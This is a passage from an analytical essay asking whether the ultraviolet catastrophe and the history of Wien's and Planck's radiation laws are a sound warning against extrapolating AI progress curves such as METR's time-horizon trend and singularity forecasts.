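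In May 2026 Scott Alexander replied, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, it may not take long. Alexander lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. The transformer was nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives a median of nine more years until an equally important advance. There is a 25% chance that the wait is at most t years when

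9 / (9 + t) = 0.75

which makes t three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is a little over five. Either way, someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should still take the possibility of AGI around 2030 seriously.

This is a good answer to anyone who takes "needs a new paradigm" to mean "not in my lifetime". But the calculation estimates when the next big advance will come, and that may not be the advance AGI needs. If there is only an even chance that it is, the 25% chance of getting the advance AGI needs within three years falls to about 12%. Advances have also come every few years lately, but Alexander's list starts with neural networks in the 1950s and multi-layer networks in 1967, then has nothing for 43 years, until 2010.

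Alexander expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly because companies already have the computing power. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that went into building larger models. His argument seems right for a method that learns from text, but a system that learns from physical experience, as LeCun and Dreyfus would recommend, might also need data that nobody has collected yet. Finally, Alexander argues that a new paradigm would probably take over where language models stop improving and continue at the same rate, so extending the current trend would still give roughly the right date. That might happen, but the current trend can't show how fast a method that nobody has invented will improve.

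## Is the ultraviolet catastrophe a sound warning against extending AI curves?

Some forecasts of AI use a formula that reaches infinity on a specific date. No real quantity does that, so a critic can reject the formula without knowing anything about language models. The famous case from physics is the ultraviolet catastrophe, in which a formula for the radiation of hot bodies implied infinite energy. If an infinity showed that a theory was wrong there, it might also show that a forecast of AI is wrong. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the formula was and how physicists discovered that it failed, and the usual account of that history is wrong.

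### The energy in a hot oven

Heated iron first gives off infrared radiation, then glows red, orange and finally nearly white as it gets hotter. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff said that one of the main tasks of physics was to find out how the strength of such radiation depends on its frequency and on the temperature (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024, *The Ultraviolet myth*). The ideal case is a black body, which absorbs all the radiation that falls on it. An oven with a small hole comes close, because light that enters the hole almost never gets out again. Kirchhoff had proved that the radiation inside depends only on the temperature, not on the material of the walls.

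The classical calculation starts by counting waves. Radiation in an oven forms standing waves, like the vibrations of a guitar string, and each wave has to fit between the walls. Short waves can do so in many more ways than long ones. Per unit of volume and frequency, the number of possible waves is 8πν²/c³, where ν is the frequency and c the speed of light. A theorem of classical physics called equipartition then gives every wave the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the two gives the Rayleigh–Jeans formula for the energy at each frequency:

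u(ν) = (8πν²/c³) × kT

This is finite at any one frequency, but the sum over all frequencies is infinite. The total energy up to a frequency F is 8πkTF³/(3c³), so doubling F multiplies the total by eight, and there is no highest frequency at which to stop. In an oven at 1,000 °C, the total up to violet light is already more than 1,000 times the energy the oven actually holds.

Max Planck's formula, from 1900, has no such problem:

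u(ν) = (8πν²/c³) × hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here h is a constant of nature, now named after Planck. In modern terms, a wave of frequency ν can take up energy only in portions of size hν. At high frequencies a portion is much larger than kT, so the heat of the oven can rarely supply even one, and these waves stay almost empty. If x stands for hν/kT, the size of a portion relative to kT, then

Planck ÷ classical = x / (e^x − 1)

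| x | Wavelength in an oven at 1,000 °C | Planck's value as a share of the classical one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 113 micrometers | 95% |
| 1 | 11 micrometers | 58% |
| 10 | 1.1 micrometers | 0.05% |

The classical formula is nearly right at long wavelengths but far too high at short ones. For green light from the same oven, its value is about 300 million times too large.

### No infinity troubled Planck

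The historian Martin Klein showed in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (1961) that nobody in 1900 was aware of a crisis over the ultraviolet catastrophe. In the usual story, physicists found that their theory predicted an infinity, and Planck invented quanta to get rid of it. The reference site nLab's *ultraviolet catastrophe* entry gives a short version, in which the absence of the catastrophe in experiments led to the quantum hypothesis.

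Lord Rayleigh first published the classical formula in June of that year, in a two-page note. He suggested that it might hold for "the graver modes", meaning low frequencies, and multiplied it by a factor that shrinks rapidly as the frequency rises. Bomark and Renstrøm point out that this factor makes the total energy finite, so the formula he proposed implied no catastrophe. Planck never referred to the note in his papers on quanta. Klein thinks Planck probably knew of it but saw nothing special in it, partly because he distrusted the statistical physics Rayleigh relied on.

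In 1905 Rayleigh published the formula without the extra factor, and James Jeans corrected a numerical mistake in it. Albert Einstein derived the same formula independently that year and pointed out that it implied infinite energy. But Jeans continued to defend equipartition and proposed that the radiation in real ovens never reaches true equilibrium. Others hoped to save classical electromagnetism by applying equipartition less widely, but according to the *Introduction to Volume 3* of Einstein's collected papers, Einstein and Ludwig Hopf ruled this out in 1910. Paul Ehrenfest named the problem "the Rayleigh-Jeans catastrophe in the ultraviolet" in 1911. His paper made little impression at the time, according to *Paul Ehrenfest on the Necessity of Quanta (1911)* (2004).

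Historians still disagree about what Planck thought he had done. Klein held that Planck took his energy portions seriously because they let him calculate constants such as the charge of the electron. Thomas Kuhn, in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894-1912*, dated the real break with classical physics to 1905 and after. *Planck, the Quantum and the Historians* sets Klein's view beside Kuhn's statement that Planck's theory "was still classical". Galison, in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, called Kuhn's book a major and already controversial reassessment. Klein and Kuhn disagreed about the meaning of Planck's quanta, but neither thought he had introduced them to remove an infinity.

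No measurement had ever shown an infinity either. Josef Stefan found in 1879 that the total radiation is finite and rises with the fourth power of the temperature. The evidence against equipartition before 1900 was a much smaller mismatch. For gases with two-atom molecules, the theorem gave a heat capacity of 7/2 in the usual units, while experiments gave about 5/2. Maxwell had studied this mismatch as early as 1859, and Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, explains that it was one of the two great difficulties Kelvin described in a well-known lecture in April 1900. Quantum theory later explained both the gases and the ovens. So a 40% error was a sign of the missing law decades before anyone worried about an infinite prediction.

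### Wien's law is the closer parallel

The formula that Planck wanted to improve was Wien's law, which Wilhelm Wien proposed in 1896. In modern notation it is

u(ν) = (8πhν³/c³) × e^(−hν/kT)

Wien's law resembles the line on a trend chart. It was simple and its theoretical basis was weak, and Rayleigh thought it "little more than a conjecture". But it fitted all the measurements then available. In May 1899 Planck argued that it followed from the second law of thermodynamics, so that any limits to its validity would be limits of the second law too. When he corrected the proofs of the published version, he had to add a note that experimenters had found deviations from the law.

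The deviations from Wien's law appeared at long wavelengths. Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901) wrote in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies* that only two groups had tested the law before them. One of the groups, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, had measured wavelengths from 1 to 6 micrometers and found a growing gap between the law and the data at the long end, according to *The Black Body and the Quantization of the World* (2025). They then extended their measurements beyond 10 micrometers. But Friedrich Paschen's measurements still supported the law in early 1900. That March, Planck re-examined his own argument and arrived at Wien's law again.

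Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum settled the question by using crystals that strongly reflect only a narrow band of infrared, which let them measure at 51 micrometers. Since Planck's formula gives the true values, it is easy to calculate how far off Wien's law was:

| Wavelength, in an oven at 1,000 °C | Wien's law as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| 2 micrometers | 99.6% |
| 6 micrometers | 85% |
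| 10 micrometers | 68% |
| 51 micrometers | 20% |

Someone who spent years refining the measurement at 2 micrometers would have been looking for an error of less than half a percent in Wien's law. The law failed plainly only when experimenters measured a part of the spectrum that nobody had measured before. In *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, Planck (1900) concluded that Wien's law was at most a limiting case and owed its very simple form to "a restriction to short wave lengths and low temperatures".

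METR's line could also be straight because its data are limited, since nearly all of them come from tasks that a program can score. If so, another year of results on the same kind of task might look as reassuring as more measurements at 2 micrometers. Testing a different kind of work, such as deciding which research question to pursue, would be the equivalent of measuring at a longer wavelength.

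The way Wien's law failed should also make critics of AI forecasts a little uncomfortable. At a fixed frequency, the factor e^(−hν/kT) approaches one as the temperature rises, so the law predicts that radiation levels off at 8πhν³/c³. According to *Max Planck and the birth of the quantum hypothesis* (Nauenberg 2016), nobody seems to have noticed this implausible consequence until Rayleigh pointed it out. Real radiation keeps increasing with temperature. At 51 micrometers, an oven at 1,000 °C gives off four times as much as Wien's ceiling. Wien's law fit well but wrongly predicted a plateau, like the S-curve that put the ceiling for time horizons at three and a half hours.

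### Planck was fitting a curve too

On Sunday 7 October 1900, Rubens and his wife visited the Plancks, and Rubens mentioned the new finding that radiation at long wavelengths was proportional to the temperature. Planck knew that Wien's law worked at short wavelengths, so he looked for a formula that would turn into Wien's law there and into the new result at long wavelengths. He worked with a quantity derived from the entropy of the oscillators he imagined in the oven's walls. In Wien's law this quantity was proportional to an oscillator's energy, and in the new data it was proportional to the square of the energy. Planck added the two terms, which was about the simplest thing he could have tried, and obtained his formula.

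Planck presented the formula on 19 October. Rubens checked it against the measurements that night and reported the next morning that it agreed everywhere. Planck, who later called the formula a "lucky intuition", spent the next two months looking for a reason it should be true. On 14 December he presented one that used the energy portions hν.

For eight weeks, then, Planck's formula for heat radiation was a fitted curve with no theory behind it. Yet it went on to agree with every more precise measurement, even far outside the range of the data he had built it from. This weakens any general rule against extending a curve that nobody can explain.

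But the same episode shows why such a curve needs further tests. When Rubens and Kurlbaum compared five formulas with their data, two fitted, Planck's and one by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke. Lummer and Jahnke's raised the ratio of frequency to temperature to the power 1.3, a number they had picked only because it matched the results. Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's formula because it was simpler. The two formulas behave alike for long waves, but at high enough frequencies Lummer and Jahnke's falls much more steeply. The long-wave measurements of October 1900 gave nobody a firm reason to prefer one of them at those frequencies. Simplicity happened to be a good guide in this case, although it had been misleading in the case of Wien's law.

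### Hut's warning about singularities

The ultraviolet comparison depends on a general argument that the astrophysicist Piet Hut makes in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017). In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite or undefined value. Hut argues that when a prediction in physics leads to one, new laws must take over before that point. We can infer from the singularity that the theory is missing something, but not what is missing.

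Hut's first example is the atom. Physicists once pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. Under classical physics, a circling electron radiates energy, so it would spiral into the nucleus in far less than a second. In the simplest model, the attraction between them would become infinite. Physicists took these results as a sign that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

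The other example is the black hole, where general relativity implies that matter at the center has infinite density. Hut says physicists use the word "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core they don't yet understand, and expect a better theory of gravity to remove the infinity. Outsiders take the word literally, and Hut thinks this has encouraged talk of a technological singularity. Many technologies have grown exponentially for a surprisingly long time, but Hut thinks nobody can extrapolate such growth beyond its "range of validity", the conditions under which a formula has been shown to hold.

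Hut doesn't mention hot ovens, though the Rayleigh–Jeans formula would have suited the argument as well as the atom does. One advantage of the atom as an example is that everybody could see at once that the prediction was false, because atoms don't collapse. With AI, the date of the supposed infinity is usually still in the future, so a critic has to object to the formula before events have contradicted it.

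### What people mean by "the singularity"

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" popular in a 1993 essay, where he argued that AI more intelligent than people would speed up progress so much that nobody today can foresee what follows. Earlier, in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In both cases the word was borrowed to describe a break in history, and Vinge's essay contains no formula that could become infinite.

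In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the inflection point of an S-curve. Only one is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, think plausible. He complains that the word "singularity" has misled critics into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and can therefore be ignored as unphysical.

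Ray Kurzweil also rejects the mathematical reading. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he says that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can't see. Densities there are large but not infinite. His example is the early internet, which grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings that interested only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, another three doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million and changed daily life. The two periods look the same on a logarithmic chart.

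This is a fair answer to Hut's complaint about infinities, but the complaint does apply to Kurzweil's less careful statements. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes literally Kurzweil's claim that progress would double in 14 years and then again in seven, and continues the series. The fifteenth doubling would take less than eight hours. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, so progress that followed the series would reach infinity, whatever metaphor Kurzweil had in mind.

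### An exponential stays finite

Most AI trend charts show exponential growth. The physicist Richard Jones (*On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*) and the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca (*Singularities*, 2024) point out that an exponential never becomes infinite, so the comparison with the catastrophe doesn't apply to METR's straight line. It does apply to hyperbolas, such as the 1960 forecast of an infinite human population, and to curves whose doubling time keeps shrinking, such as one of the curves behind *AI 2027*.

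People can easily mistake an exponential for something that is about to become infinite. If a quantity doubles every four months, seven eighths of its present height on a linear axis comes from the past year, so the line seems to shoot upward at the right-hand edge whatever year the chart ends. An essay in Veneer Magazine similarly objects that the apparent takeoff in Kurzweil's charts is always "just about now".

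A defender of the comparison could point out that the Rayleigh–Jeans formula is also finite at every frequency, and that it grows only with the square of the frequency, eventually much more slowly than an exponential. Being finite at each point is therefore not enough to make a formula safe to extend. But the oven contains waves of all frequencies at once, so the formula predicts infinite energy in an oven that can be measured today. An exponential in time implies only a finite amount of growth by any given date. It can still reach absurd values, but a forecast that ends in 2030 doesn't depend on the curve's value in 2060.

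### How much does an infinity discredit a model?

Even a formula that does become infinite may be useful before it gets there. Sandberg's survey describes two equations for growing knowledge that differ only slightly. If X is the amount of knowledge, it grows in one of them at a relative rate of 1 + ln X, and in the other at 1 + (ln X)². Both start from X = 1:

| Time | X with rate 1 + ln X | X with rate 1 + (ln X)² |
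|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 1.57 | 45 | infinite |

For three quarters of the period, the curves stay within 30% of each other, and for most of that time the one that never becomes infinite is higher. METR's error bars are too wide to distinguish them. If the data up to time 1.2 are good evidence for one curve over that period, they are almost equally good evidence for the other. It is reasonable to reject the second equation because it becomes infinite at 1.57, but that is no reason to reject its value at 1.0, where the other equation gives nearly the same value.

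Sandberg therefore recommends judging a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present, and treating a singularity as a sign that some other factor will become important near that date. He criticizes economists who choose their equations to rule out infinite growth, because nobody needs an abstract model to hold forever. He has a point, but a good fit to the past is a low standard, which the population formula met for almost 2,000 years of data.

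Jones gives an example from his own field of an infinity that does no harm. The physicist Sam Edwards described polymers, which are long chain molecules, as worms that wiggle on every scale. His theory contains infinities because it ignores the fact that a real chain is made of atoms and can't wiggle on scales smaller than they are. Edwards knew this and didn't care, since the theory works very well on larger scales. Physicists can trust it there because they know where and why it fails, but AI forecasters rarely know that about their curves.

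However, we can fairly easily name something that would keep AI growth from becoming infinite: the time each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to complete the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. For AI, the loop consists of building a better model and then using it to build the next one. Training models, making chips, and running experiments all take time.

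A limit on the speed of the loop can remove a hyperbola's infinity and make almost no difference to the forecast. Suppose a time horizon is now 16 hours and follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in eight months. Its doublings take four months, two months, one month, half a month and so on. If no doubling can take less than a month, the horizon after eight months is 256 hours instead of infinite. But it passes 167 hours, or one work-month, less than a week later than on the original hyperbola.

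### When will the curve fail, and in which direction?

The frequency at which the Rayleigh–Jeans formula fails cannot be calculated from the formula itself. Apart from the frequency ν, the formula contains only the temperature T, Boltzmann's constant k and the speed of light, and no combination of those gives a frequency. The formula breaks down where hν is about as large as kT, so calculating that frequency requires Planck's constant, h. Planck had obtained a good value for h in 1899 by fitting Wien's law to data, and he could not have derived one from the infinite energy that the Rayleigh–Jeans formula predicts.

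An exponential growth curve also doesn't show where it will fail, because its starting value and doubling time don't determine a ceiling. To predict that point, a critic needs a number from outside the curve, such as a limit on one of the inputs to AI progress. An argument based on such a number would be just as strong without the comparison to the ultraviolet catastrophe.

The direction of the failure is also uncertain. The classical formula predicted too much radiation at short wavelengths, and Wien's law predicted too little at long ones. People who cite the catastrophe usually have the first case in mind and expect AI to fall below the curve. If an exponential is a poor model, though, AI could also progress faster than it predicts. Someone who said in 2023 that the seven-month trend would soon stop holding would have been right, but AI then improved faster than the trend.

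The classical formula was also derived from general principles, whereas METR's line is fitted to data. Once physicists knew the value of k, they had nothing left to adjust in the formula, so its failure meant that equipartition, the theory of electromagnetism, or both had to be wrong. If METR's trend bends next year, forecasters will fit another line. No law of nature will be in doubt, so a failed extrapolation teaches us less than the failure in physics did.

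### A finite threshold

Radio astronomers still use the Rayleigh–Jeans formula. For radio waves of one gigahertz at room temperature, it is too high by less than 0.01%. The infinite total doesn't affect their work because they never add up the whole spectrum. They can rely on the formula at one gigahertz because they know how far that frequency is from where the formula fails.

AGI is a finite threshold in the same sense. Alfonseca doubts that machines will ever overtake human intelligence, but he says that doing so would only require one curve to cross another, not an infinite value. He would rather call that crossing a critical point than a singularity. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, so the two cross without any acceleration. The crossing may still surprise people if they pay little attention to machines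 much less capable than themselves.

Very rapid change doesn't require infinities either. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarizes, fitted the history of the world economy with three successive exponentials. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each change of era made growth more than a hundred times as fast, and if AI did the same, the economy would double in about three weeks. Nothing in this model becomes infinite, so a critic would have to attack it on other grounds. Two earlier changes are very thin evidence for a third, and an economy that doubled every three weeks would soon run short of materials.

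The useful part of Hut's warning is the phrase "range of validity", because a forecaster then has to explain why the threshold should lie inside that range. The case is reasonably good for the work-month, which is only a few doublings away on the same general kind of task. It is much weaker for AGI, which includes kinds of work that the chart has hardly sampled. Similarly, Wien's law held up well at wavelengths close to those it had been tested on, but gave a fifth of the true value at 51 micrometers.

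Critics also have to say where they think the range ends. In May 2023, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) argued that everything that looks exponential eventually slows down, and that AI would "quite soon" run into limits of computing power, algorithms and data. Over the next three years, the longest time horizon doubled about eight times. Hartmann may yet be right about the limits, but knowing that growth ends did not help predict those eight doublings. Nor would it have helped an experimenter in 1900 predict the wavelength at which Wien's law would fail.
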